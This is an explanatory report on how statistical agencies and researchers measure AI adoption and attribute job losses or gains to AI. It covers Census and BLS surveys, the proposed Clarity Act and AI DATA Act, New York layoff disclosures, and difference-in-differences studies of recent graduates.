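Other lists from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) would have given different totals. Its *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) also named 18 occupations that AI might affect, based on the case studies. Only paralegals were on both lists. The 18 occupations included software developers, lawyers and civil engineers, and had about 5.1 million jobs in 2023. BLS expected 15 of them to grow.

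The January 2026 article had a newer list of 24 occupations. BLS had removed one occupation, models, and added seven, including radiologists, tutors, and billing and posting clerks. It expected 14 of the 24 to grow by 2034. The seven additions had about 1.3 million jobs in 2024, so Bloomberg's total would have been about that much larger with the newer list, simply because BLS had given more examples.

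## Surveys that ask workers and firms about AI

Several statistical agencies now ask workers or their employers about AI use, the most direct way to find out how many people in an occupation use it. The BLS exposure categories don't measure this. In recent American surveys, the share reporting AI use ranges from about one in ten firms to more than half of workers, depending on who answers and what counts as use.

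### One question to 200,000 businesses

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. The sample is about 1.2 million private nonfarm employers. The bureau contacts a sixth of them every two weeks, so each firm gets the questions every 12 weeks for a year. A firm answers for all its locations together, whereas the green jobs surveys went to single establishments.

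The original question was whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. In the first round, 3.7% of firms said yes, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024). The figure was 5.4% by the end of February 2024 and 10% by September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG).

The wording excluded many uses of AI. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce a service, but a bakery that writes its advertisements with AI could reasonably answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use immediately rose to about 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at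 about 18%. The new wording raised the rate about as much as the previous two years of growth had.

Since then the rate has risen slowly. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The increase was among firms with at least 20 employees.

The old question had already misled some readers. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from results released on November 20 that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". The Bureau had begun asking the broader question three days before that release. The article also described the 11% as the share of Americans using AI at work, but an employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or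 not they use it themselves.

### How Europe asks

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and 21% for production. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it for production.

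Economists at the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used this relationship to predict how American firms would answer a broader question. In early 2025 about 7% of firms reported using AI in production, which implied that about 34% used it for some purpose. The same method applied to the October 2025 rate gives 45%. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, 17% of firms reported using AI.

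The narrow wording therefore explains only part of the difference between the American and European results. The St. Louis Fed economists suggest that firms recall more uses when they see a list of eight technologies than when they answer a general question. That is plausible, but the European relationship may also not hold for American firms.

For Britain, the best comparison is a research survey of senior executives reported in the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. It found that roughly 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had adopted AI. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the gap between this survey and the official ones to weighting, which gives large firms more influence on the result.

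### What firms say about headcount

The Census Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions to its business survey. One of them asks how the use of AI affected the business's total employment in the last six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the answers from both rounds:

| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
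|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Did not change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Census Bureau researchers, also gives 2% for decreases in the second round. Its abstract describes this as 2% "of firms", but firms that report no AI use skip the question on the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) form, so the percentages are almost certainly shares of AI-using firms. If about a fifth of firms use AI, about 0.4% of all firms said that AI had cut their headcount, and about 0.5% said that AI had increased it.

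These answers can't be used to count jobs, because a company that cut one post and a company that cut 900 both answer "decreased". The question also covers only the net change in each firm. If the hypothetical law firm left a paralegal's post empty because of AI and hired two people to run its new software, it would answer "increased", and the lost post wouldn't appear in the results. The Bureau also didn't ask firms that don't use AI, such as one that laid off staff after losing clients to a rival with better software.

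Some of the "did not change" answers may come from respondents who weren't sure. The Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) shows that the draft used in testing offered "do not know" as an answer on employment, but the final form dropped that option. A manager who can't tell whether the firm would have hired more people without AI will probably choose "did not change".

Even so, the result is good evidence that very few managers at AI-using firms had noticed an effect on headcount by early 2026, though it is weaker evidence that there was no effect. In a presentation titled *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Census Bureau economist Jarmin (2026) says it is difficult to attribute effects to AI from this survey or others. Forecasts are also uncertain. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives expected AI to cut employment at their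 firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

Changes in tasks are more common than changes in headcount. According to Tabarrok, 44% of AI-using firms said AI had supplemented or enhanced an employee's task, 10% that it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% that it had introduced a new one. The Census researchers report that 91% of firms used AI to augment tasks and 66% used it only for that purpose. The figures are consistent if the researchers left out firms that answered "none of the above", because 44 is 91% of about 48. The 66% would then be calculated from only about half of AI-using firms, although the abstract applies it to "users".

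Firms that used AI in more business functions, or had made more operational changes to accommodate it, were more likely to report a cut in employment. Once the researchers accounted for both, the number of tasks for which employees used AI was not significantly linked to cuts. These are only correlations, but they suggest that counting workers who use chatbots would be a poor guide to where firms are cutting jobs.

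### What workers say

Workers report far more AI use than firms do. In March 2026 the Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey included questions about using AI on the job for 11 tasks, such as writing, coding and searching for information. About 55% of workers had used it for at least one, according to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*. Searching for information or technical help was the most common use, at 37%.

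That 55% includes many occasional users. Of those who had used AI, 30% hadn't used it in the previous week, 46% had used it on some days and 24% had used it every day. So about 39% of all workers had used AI in the previous week, and about 13% had used it daily. An agency could publish any of these three figures as the share of workers who use AI, and the largest is about four times the smallest.

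The table puts the main American results side by side:

| Who answers | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Producing goods or services, last two weeks | September 2025 | 10% of firms |
| Firms | Any business function, last two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% of firms |
| Firms | The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% of employment |
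| Firms | Employees used AI for work tasks, last six months | November 2025 to January 2026 | 23% of firms |
| Firms | The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 41% of employment |
| Workers | Any of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% of workers |
| Workers | At least one day in the last week | March 2026 | 39% of workers |

### Why firms and workers give different answers

Much of the gap comes from counting different things. Suppose a town has nine firms of ten employees each and one firm of 110. Only the large firm has adopted AI, and 40 of its employees use it. Ten people across the small firms also use a chatbot on their own accounts without telling anyone. Surveys of this town could correctly report that 10% of firms use AI, that 55% of workers (110 of 200) have an employer that uses it, or that 25% of workers (50 of 200) use it themselves.

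In spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Very small firms are numerous but employ few people, so they lower the rate of AI use for firms much more than the rate for workers.

The St. Louis Fed economists go a little too far in calling the gap between firms and workers "mostly illusory" after accounting for the old question's narrow wording. Even under the new wording, AI-using firms employ 32% of workers, while 39% of workers say they used AI in the previous week. If both figures are right, at least 7% of workers used AI at employers that did not report using it, and the true share must be higher because not everyone at an AI-using firm uses AI. Timing and coverage could explain part of the difference, since the business survey leaves out government offices and people who work for themselves. But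 the Census researchers also found employees using AI in some firms that had not formally adopted it, and the reverse in others.

### Adoption, task by task

The most detailed survey of workers comes from Bick and colleagues, whose criticism of chat records came up earlier. They use the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey that has included questions about generative AI since August 2024. Nobody can ask a respondent about thousands of tasks, so the survey first establishes each worker's detailed occupation and then shows the ten most important work activities that O\*NET lists for it. Workers mark the ones they regularly do, and then the ones for which they have used generative AI. From four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, the researchers calculated an adoption rate for each task:

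adoption rate = workers who use generative AI for the task / workers who regularly do the task

If 100 surveyed claims assistants and other workers regularly write letters to customers, and 40 of them use AI to do so, the rate of AI use for that task is 40%. This measure has a known denominator, unlike the companies' chat records, because the survey also counts people who do the task without AI.

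Adoption was highest in business, finance, computer and other professional and managerial occupations, and for tasks such as analyzing data and writing. It was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people. Task rankings were stable across survey rounds, which suggests respondents were not answering at random.

The survey also provides a test of the exposure scores from Eloundou, Felten, Webb and an earlier study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Some of the unexplained variation must be sampling noise, but the errors also follow a pattern. Clerical and administrative work tends to have high exposure and comparatively low adoption, perhaps because of privacy rules or workers' limited technical skills.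 Adoption is higher than the scores predict where workers have a lot of autonomy.

The survey results differ even more from the chat records. Bick and colleagues compared their task rates with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the chat records but 22% in the survey. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the classifiers' bias toward generic activities such as editing. In the August 2026 version of their paper, 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include editing as a task. That is higher than the 1.6% Yin and Ogut quoted, but still far below editing's share of ChatGPT conversations.

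However, the survey is an imperfect standard for judging the chat records. Chat records measure the volume of use, so one programmer with 500 conversations counts for more than 100 teachers with one each, while the survey measures how many people use AI at all. The survey can also miss use outside the ten listed activities, such as an accountant's attempt to write a program.

The most important finding for counting jobs is that adoption is "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. An agency that labeled whole occupations as using AI would usually count more non-users than users. Bick and colleagues conclude that knowing which workers adopt AI may matter as much as knowing which tasks it helps with.

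### New questions in the United States and Canada

The BLS plans to add questions about AI to its American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027. Respondents account for everything they did over 24 hours. The new questions would cover whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, how AI use varies between occupations and demographic groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the BLS had opened a two-month comment period and still needed clearance from the Office of Management and Budget.

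No other federal survey connects AI use to a record of a person's day, and the diary could show whether people who use AI spend less time working. It may be less informative about the work itself. If a paralegal's diary shows only "work" from nine to five, researchers will know that the paralegal used AI for drafting but not for how long.

Statistics Canada asked workers about AI in a September 2026 supplement to its monthly Labour Force Survey. On the form in its *Labour Market Indicators* (2026), people report whether they used generative AI or other automation technologies in their main job in the last 12 months. Users of generative AI then report how often they use it, from daily to a few times a year, and for what proportion of their tasks, from "almost all" to "almost no" tasks. People who don't use it choose from reasons that include company policy, lack of access and its not applying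 to their job.

With these scales, Statistics Canada can distinguish someone who tried a chatbot twice from someone who depends on it, which a yes-or-no question can't do. But the choices overlap, because "generative AI tools" and "natural language processing" could both describe ChatGPT. One member of the household also fills in the form for everyone, and may not know how often a spouse or adult child uses AI at work.

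The Census Bureau wants to repeat its AI supplement with minor changes, according to *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey*. FAI's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, one of the outside proposals, calls for three monthly questions in the Current Population Survey.

### Can respondents answer?

When the Census Bureau tested its first AI questions in 2023, most respondents understood them. The most common difficulty was deciding what counts as AI. Some respondents worked in finance or accounting and didn't know what the rest of their company was doing.

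About one firm in ten answered "do not know" in 2023–24, and these firms averaged 49 employees, compared with 34 for firms that used AI and 19 for those that didn't. Firms that knew neither whether they were using AI nor whether they would be in six months employed 18.8% of workers. Respondents at large companies, where AI use is most common, are the least likely to know whether their firm uses it. Studies based on an earlier Census survey left out the "do not know" answers, which makes adoption look higher, while Bonney and colleagues kept them in.

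Surveys have even more trouble counting AI that is built into other software. Suppose an update to the law firm's search program adds automatic summaries of cases. The paralegals may read these every day without thinking of them as AI, and the partners never decided to adopt AI. Bonney and colleagues call such firms "unknowing users" and accept that their estimates may miss them. The examples on the form don't make clear what counts as AI. Both Census surveys mention machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, so a worker who dictates text messages could answer yes, while one who uses a chatbot but doesn't know the technical terms could answer no.

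Product names are easier to recognize. The longer business questionnaire gives ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and several others as examples of generative AI. But companies rename and replace their products, so the Bureau will have to revise the list, and any revision could change the answers even if nobody's work has changed.

Managers can't report AI use that employees hide from them, so it is better to ask workers about unapproved use, though some will still be reluctant to admit breaking a company rule. Firms do seem to know their own plans fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they expected to use AI within six months, and the actual rate by the end of June was in line with that.

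Employers in the GGS survey had to give a percentage, which is harder than answering yes or no, but most could work it out from their accounts, and the survey gave them examples suited to their industry. A company's accounts may show what it pays for AI software but not who uses it, and the Census Bureau gives a law firm and a foundry the same examples. About 70% of sampled establishments answered the GGS survey for 2010, compared with about 10% of businesses for the Bureau's second AI supplement. The Bureau adjusts its weights for non-response, but this may not help if firms that are enthusiastic about AI are more willing to answer.

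The BLS survey of green practices, the closer precedent, asked how many employees spent more than half their time on them. The Census Bureau does not ask firms a comparable question about AI. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, similarly complains that federal questions about firms' AI use are often yes-or-no and not linked to data on what happens to their workers. The only job count the bureau's business survey can provide is the number of people who work for firms that use AI, about 32% of employment, which includes workers such as cleaners whose own jobs may not involve AI.

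## Attributing lost and new jobs to AI

Whether AI destroyed or created a job depends on how many people the firm would have employed without AI, which nobody can observe. This makes attribution harder than reporting whether a firm uses AI or judging whether AI could help with a task. Employers can estimate the number for their own firms, but their answers vary widely depending on who asks. In the first year of a New York State form, no company attributed layoffs to AI or automation, while employers across the country publicly blamed AI for more than 140,000 planned job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026.

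### A hundred layoffs with two causes

Suppose an insurer employs 300 claims assistants. It loses customers and has a sixth fewer claims to handle. In the same year, it buys an AI tool that reduces the staff time per claim by a fifth. It then lays off 100 assistants.

| What happens | Assistants needed | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 300 | 0 |
| Sales fall, no AI | 300 × 5/6 = 250 | 50 |
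| AI, steady sales | 300 × 4/5 = 240 | 60 |
| Both | 300 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 200 | 100 |

Without AI, the insurer would have cut 50 jobs, so AI seems to account for the other 50. But if sales had held steady, AI would have led to 60 cuts. The separate effects add up to 110, more than the 100 people who left, because AI saves less labor when there are fewer claims. A manager could honestly give either 50 or 60 as the effect of AI. If customers had kept coming, the insurer might also have kept everyone and taken on more business, in which case the answer would be zero.

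If the insurer also planned to hire 40 assistants for a new office but hires only 30 because of the tool, the ten jobs it never advertises will not show up in layoff notices, vacancies or unemployment claims.

New jobs are just as hard to attribute. If the tool lets the insurer lower its prices and win customers, the insurer may hire ten salespeople who never use AI. AI led to those jobs, but it also led to any layoffs at the rival that lost the customers.

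### What the Clarity Act would count

A bill in the US Congress, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would require large employers to report AI's effects on jobs every quarter. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on November 5, 2025. It covers publicly traded companies and federal agencies. The Labor Department would decide which private companies to add, based on factors such as revenue and number of employees.

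Each employer would report four numbers:

1. People it laid off, if the layoffs were "substantially due to" AI replacing or automating their functions.
2. People it hired, if the hiring was substantially due to its use of AI.
3. Positions that someone held at any point in the previous quarter and that it has decided not to fill, substantially because AI replaced or automated their functions.
4. People it is retraining for a reason substantially due to AI.

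Employers would have 30 days after the end of each quarter to report, and the results would go on the BLS website within 60 days. That leaves about a month for checking. In the green jobs survey, BLS staff needed a second year of data to find many of the errors.

The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law but doesn't define "substantially". At the insurer, AI and falling sales both contributed to every layoff. The insurer should report all 100 if "substantially" means "to a considerable degree", but if it means "mainly", it could report none by arguing that AI was no more than half the cause. A manager who divides the layoffs between the two causes would report 50 or 60. The bill gives no basis for choosing among these answers, so a national total would add up figures that employers calculated under different rules.

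The first count also leaves out some layoffs that most people would connect with AI. If the insurer dismissed 20 marketing staff to pay for the tool, it wouldn't report those layoffs, because AI didn't take over their work. The rival that lost customers wouldn't report its layoffs either.

The third count is a sensible attempt to include jobs that disappear without a layoff, but its time limit is tight. Suppose a paralegal retires in March from a law firm large enough to be covered. The post counts if the partners decide in May to leave it empty because of AI, but not if they wait until October to decide, because nobody held it in the previous quarter. Positions that a firm would have created without AI never count.

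Read literally, the bill can also count one lost job twice. An employer that lays someone off because AI has taken over the work usually also decides not to refill the position, so the job belongs in both the first and third counts.

The bill would require employers to give the industry for each reported effect but not the occupation, so the results could show that insurers had cut jobs without showing whether those jobs belonged to claims assistants or programmers. It also sets no penalty for failing to report.

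The Senate version has gained two cosponsors, Tim Kaine and Marsha Blackburn, according to PRIA, a site that tracks legislation. PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* lists it as still in committee. Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, and two colleagues introduced the House version (2026) on June 18, 2026. It has the same four counts and also leaves "substantially" undefined. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

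Another proposal handles mixed causes better. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, a law firm's summary, describes a House discussion draft from June 2026 that would change the notices employers must already file before mass layoffs. Employers would have to say whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate the percentage of job losses due to it. The insurer could then report 50% or 60% instead of all or nothing. The figure would still be a manager's guess, but readers could see that AI was only part of the cause.

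### What employers told the BLS about mass layoffs

The BLS asked employers for the reasons behind mass layoffs until the 2013 budget cuts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013) gives the last full year of results:

| Reason employers gave | Workers separated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business demand, such as a completed contract | 461,328 | 36.7% |
| Seasonal work and vacation periods | 402,445 | 32.0% |
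| Employer didn't know or refused to say | 198,255 | 15.8% |
| Financial issues | 85,946 | 6.8% |
| Organizational changes | 71,128 | 5.7% |
| Automation or technological advances | 1,613 | 0.1% |
| All other reasons | 36,497 | 2.9% |

Employers attributed only ten of the 6,500 layoffs to automation. Employers who gave no reason laid off more than 120 times as many workers as those who named automation.

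Automation may really have caused few sudden, large layoffs, since firms often introduce machines gradually. But the categories made automation easy to miss. Each layoff appears under a single reason, and the list included "reorganization or restructuring" (44,088 workers) and "cost control" (32,017). A company that reorganized around new software to save money could truthfully have chosen either. The earlier comparison with research on imports also suggests that employers can understate indirect causes. In 2011 they attributed only 1,214 separations to import competition.

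The BLS had a better way of recording moves of work to another location, which it tracked separately from the main reason for a layoff. According to the *Mass Layoffs Summary* for the fourth quarter of 2012, 29 layoffs involved such a move, and employers gave organizational changes as the economic reason for 34% of them. If employers had been able to choose only one reason, some of those moves would probably have gone unrecorded. A separate question about AI could similarly let the insurer report both falling sales and AI.

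### Blaming AI in public but not on a form

In March 2025, New York's labor department added a separate question, with a mandatory checkbox, to the notice that employers must generally file 90 days before a large layoff or closure. The form asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Employers who tick the box then say whether the technology was AI or something else (TheWrap, *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI*). The filing rules cover layoffs of 250 or more full-time employees, or of 25 or more if they make up at least a third of the site's staff (Gutstein and Uddin 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

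The National Law Review reported that after just over a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had named AI or automation. The insurer in the example would have had to tick the box, because the technology only needs to have contributed.

Public announcements give a very different picture. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly tally of the cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total at 75,321 in November 2026 and 692,510 for the year so far. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, gives the part that employers attributed to AI:

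| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| Since 2023, when the AI tally began | 214,218 | not given |

The 2026 figure is 160% higher than the one for the same months of 2025, which implies that employers blamed AI for about 55,000 cuts, or 5% of the total, in those months of 2025. If 5% of the New York companies had blamed AI, about eight would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough, because a few large companies can make up much of the national total, but it suggests that the New York count of zero is too low.

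Employers have reasons to explain job cuts differently to different audiences. Replacing staff with AI sounds better to investors than losing customers. Congressman Steven Horsford said that too many companies use AI "as cover to push workers out" (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, though as an AI investor he has his own reasons to play down job losses. Giving the same explanation on a government form offers a company little benefit and may harm its reputation, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes. Confidential surveys reduce both incentives, and few AI-using firms told the Census Bureau's survey that AI had reduced their headcount.

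Another limit of the Challenger tally is that it counts planned job cuts, some of which take years to carry out or never happen. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The tally seems to have included the whole plan at once, since the month's cuts included 16,807 at consumer products companies and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. If the company's cuts were also attributed to AI, they may account for most of that month's AI total. That total was more than 16 times October's, a jump that reflects the timing of a few announcements more than a sudden change in what AI can do. The tally also misses small, unannounced layoffs and jobs that employers leave unfilled.

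### Asking workers why they lost or found a job

Workers can report job losses that their employers don't announce. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 employed American adults in summer 2026 and described it in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, such as AI data labeler, and 9% said they had received a promotion they believed was related to AI.

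The survey can't support an estimate for all of the roughly 160 million employed Americans. Applying its 3% to them would mean that nearly five million people had lost a job to AI, more than 20 times the Challenger total for about the same period. The 3% comes from fewer than 40 people, and about as many respondents were "not sure" whether AI had affected their jobs. With an event this rare, a few mistakes can badly distort the estimate. If 2% of respondents wrongly blamed AI for an ordinary layoff, two-thirds of the reported losses would be false.

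Dixon acknowledges that workers can't know whether AI was responsible, and that members of an online panel may differ from other workers. The survey also included nobody who was out of work, so it missed people who lost a job to AI and hadn't found another. That omission would make the 3% too low, while workers wrongly blaming AI would make it too high.

The figures for new jobs don't measure job creation either. A company that moves or promotes a lawyer into a new post as "AI compliance specialist" has filled a job that didn't exist before, but its headcount grows only if it hires someone to fill the lawyer's old job. Subtracting the 3% from the 6% therefore wouldn't show how many jobs AI had added.

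### Comparing more and less exposed groups

Economists can avoid asking anyone about causes. They compare how employment changed in groups with high and low exposure to AI, a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the more exposed group − change in the less exposed group

Suppose the share of graduates employed soon after college falls from 80% to 74% in majors highly exposed to AI, and from 78% to 77% in less exposed ones. The estimated effect of AI is −6 − (−1), or −5 percentage points. This calculation uses the change in less exposed majors to estimate what would have happened in highly exposed majors without AI, so it works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

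The Census Bureau published a study of this kind, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), in September 2026. Orr, Tucker and Warren scored each college major by how exposed to AI the occupations its graduates had typically entered were. A major would score 0.6 if 60% of its graduates went into an occupation that scored 0.8 and 40% into one that scored 0.3. They then used graduation records linked to employment and earnings data, which cover graduates in any field of work.

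After ChatGPT's release, graduates in the tenth of majors most exposed to AI became five percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) attributes about half of the fall in earnings to moves into different industries, mainly lower-paying ones such as restaurants and retail. The gaps narrowed as graduates gained experience but didn't close during the study.

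An earlier Census Bureau paper found that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% over ten quarters. Tucker, who worked on both papers, told Gioino that "the decline in hires is the primary cause". Layoff notices and the Challenger tally miss such a decline because they don't count people who were never hired, such as a graduate who can't get a job at a software company.

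These results are strong evidence that graduates in exposed fields had a harder time after 2022, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that the most exposed graduates' earnings had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release, and that technology companies were already cutting back. The timing also casts a little doubt on AI as the cause, because hiring turned down within months of the release, yet few firms told the Census Bureau in 2023 that they used AI in production. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to help later, but cutbacks at technology companies could also explain much of the early fall in hiring.

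Payroll data suggest that the technology industry isn't the whole explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. However, it shrank when they accounted for the education each occupation requires, and it was smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses.

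### A study that found no rise in unemployment

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with unemployment in earlier summers, among older graduates and among young people without degrees. It found no significant increase. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

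This conflicts less with the Census Bureau results than it seems to. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't reflect the lower pay. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, most of which came after ChatGPT's release. If AI had already reduced hiring in 2023, and hiring had stayed low, there would be no new rise in unemployment in 2026. The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect. Even so, the study is good evidence against the sudden surge in graduate unemployment that some business leaders had predicted for that summer.

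Other economists are also divided over AI's role in the weak job market for graduates. Smith (2026), in the Dallas Fed article *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, concludes that AI has reduced demand for some positions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that exposure to AI doesn't appear to explain the weak market for young graduates.

### Why a 19% gap is not a number of lost jobs

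Comparisons between groups can show who is falling behind and whether the cause is fewer hires or more layoffs. They can also support a cautious claim that AI contributed, if the gap persists after researchers rule out other explanations. But they don't identify which people lost out because of AI, and the estimates can change depending on which rater scored the occupations.

It is tempting to multiply the 19% by the number of young workers in exposed occupations and call the result jobs lost to AI. But the 19% combines a fall of about 11% in the more exposed occupations with growth of about 10% in the less exposed ones:

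shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Some of that growth may be due to AI. Suppose a town has 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in less exposed ones. Employers cut 100 of the exposed jobs because of AI, and the workers who lose them all find jobs in shops and restaurants, which leaves 900 workers in exposed occupations and 1,100 in the others. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the others, they would also have 1,100 workers, so the shortfall is 200 jobs, or 18%. But AI eliminated only 100 exposed jobs, and total employment in the town hasn't changed.

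The method also can't detect effects that AI has on both groups equally. If AI made the economy grow and raised employment by 5% in every occupation, the shortfall would still be 18%, as it would if AI reduced employment by 5% everywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore give no national total of jobs lost, and they describe their findings as "early, descriptive indicators" rather than causal estimates.

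## Choosing what official statistics should count

Congress has asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) for something close to a count of jobs lost to AI, which comparing more and less exposed groups doesn't provide. In a statement accompanying the Labor Department's 2026 budget, it encouraged the BLS to evaluate AI's effect on the economy, including "job loss, creation, and displacement". The statement doesn't define these terms or specify how to measure them. Most of the proposals that followed would collect more data on hiring, departures and AI use, and few would produce a total.

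### From a budget directive to two bills

In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), five Democrats and four Republicans suggested how to carry out the directive. They wanted to add AI questions to the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, and a new group of young people to the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows the same Americans for decades. They also wanted to expand the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which employers report their openings, hires and departures each month. Employers would also report the occupations and wages of the people they hired or lost, and how many hires, job postings and layoffs were "directly related" to their use of AI. Of these proposals, only the last would count jobs attributed to AI. Two signatories, Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, had already proposed a similar count in their Clarity Act.

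Three other signatories introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, on June 10. It would require:

- a monthly employer survey of openings, hires and departures by industry, occupation and area
- a household survey of how people spend their time, including their use of digital tools at work
- surveys that follow the same people for years, with a new group every ten years
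- questions about AI in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, with quarterly results

An annual report would then combine these data. The bill doesn't create a category of "AI jobs", so nobody would have to decide whether a floor sweeper at an AI company has one. It also refers mostly to changes "associated with" AI, which agencies can document more easily than changes caused by AI.

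JOLTS, the American Time Use Survey and the National Longitudinal Surveys already cover most of the first three items. The main addition is occupation in the monthly job flows. A legal duty would make these surveys harder to drop in a budget cut, which is how the green jobs count ended. But the bill only authorizes "such sums as may be necessary", so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Like the Clarity Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

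Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the AI DATA Act, had already introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which focuses more on causes. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The Labor Department would also develop benchmarks for which tasks AI can automate and encourage companies to share data on how they use AI. At a Senate hearing on the bill in July, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked Congress to set standard definitions. The AI DATA Act would only partly do this, because it takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law but doesn't specify what counts as using AI.

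### Three questions a month

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has drafted questions for two of the three surveys in the senators' letter. For the Current Population Survey, it proposes asking each month whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often they used it, and whether their employer provides it. The survey already records each person's occupation, hours and earnings, so researchers could compare AI users with non-users in the same occupation. Exposure scores don't allow that comparison because everyone in an occupation gets the same score.

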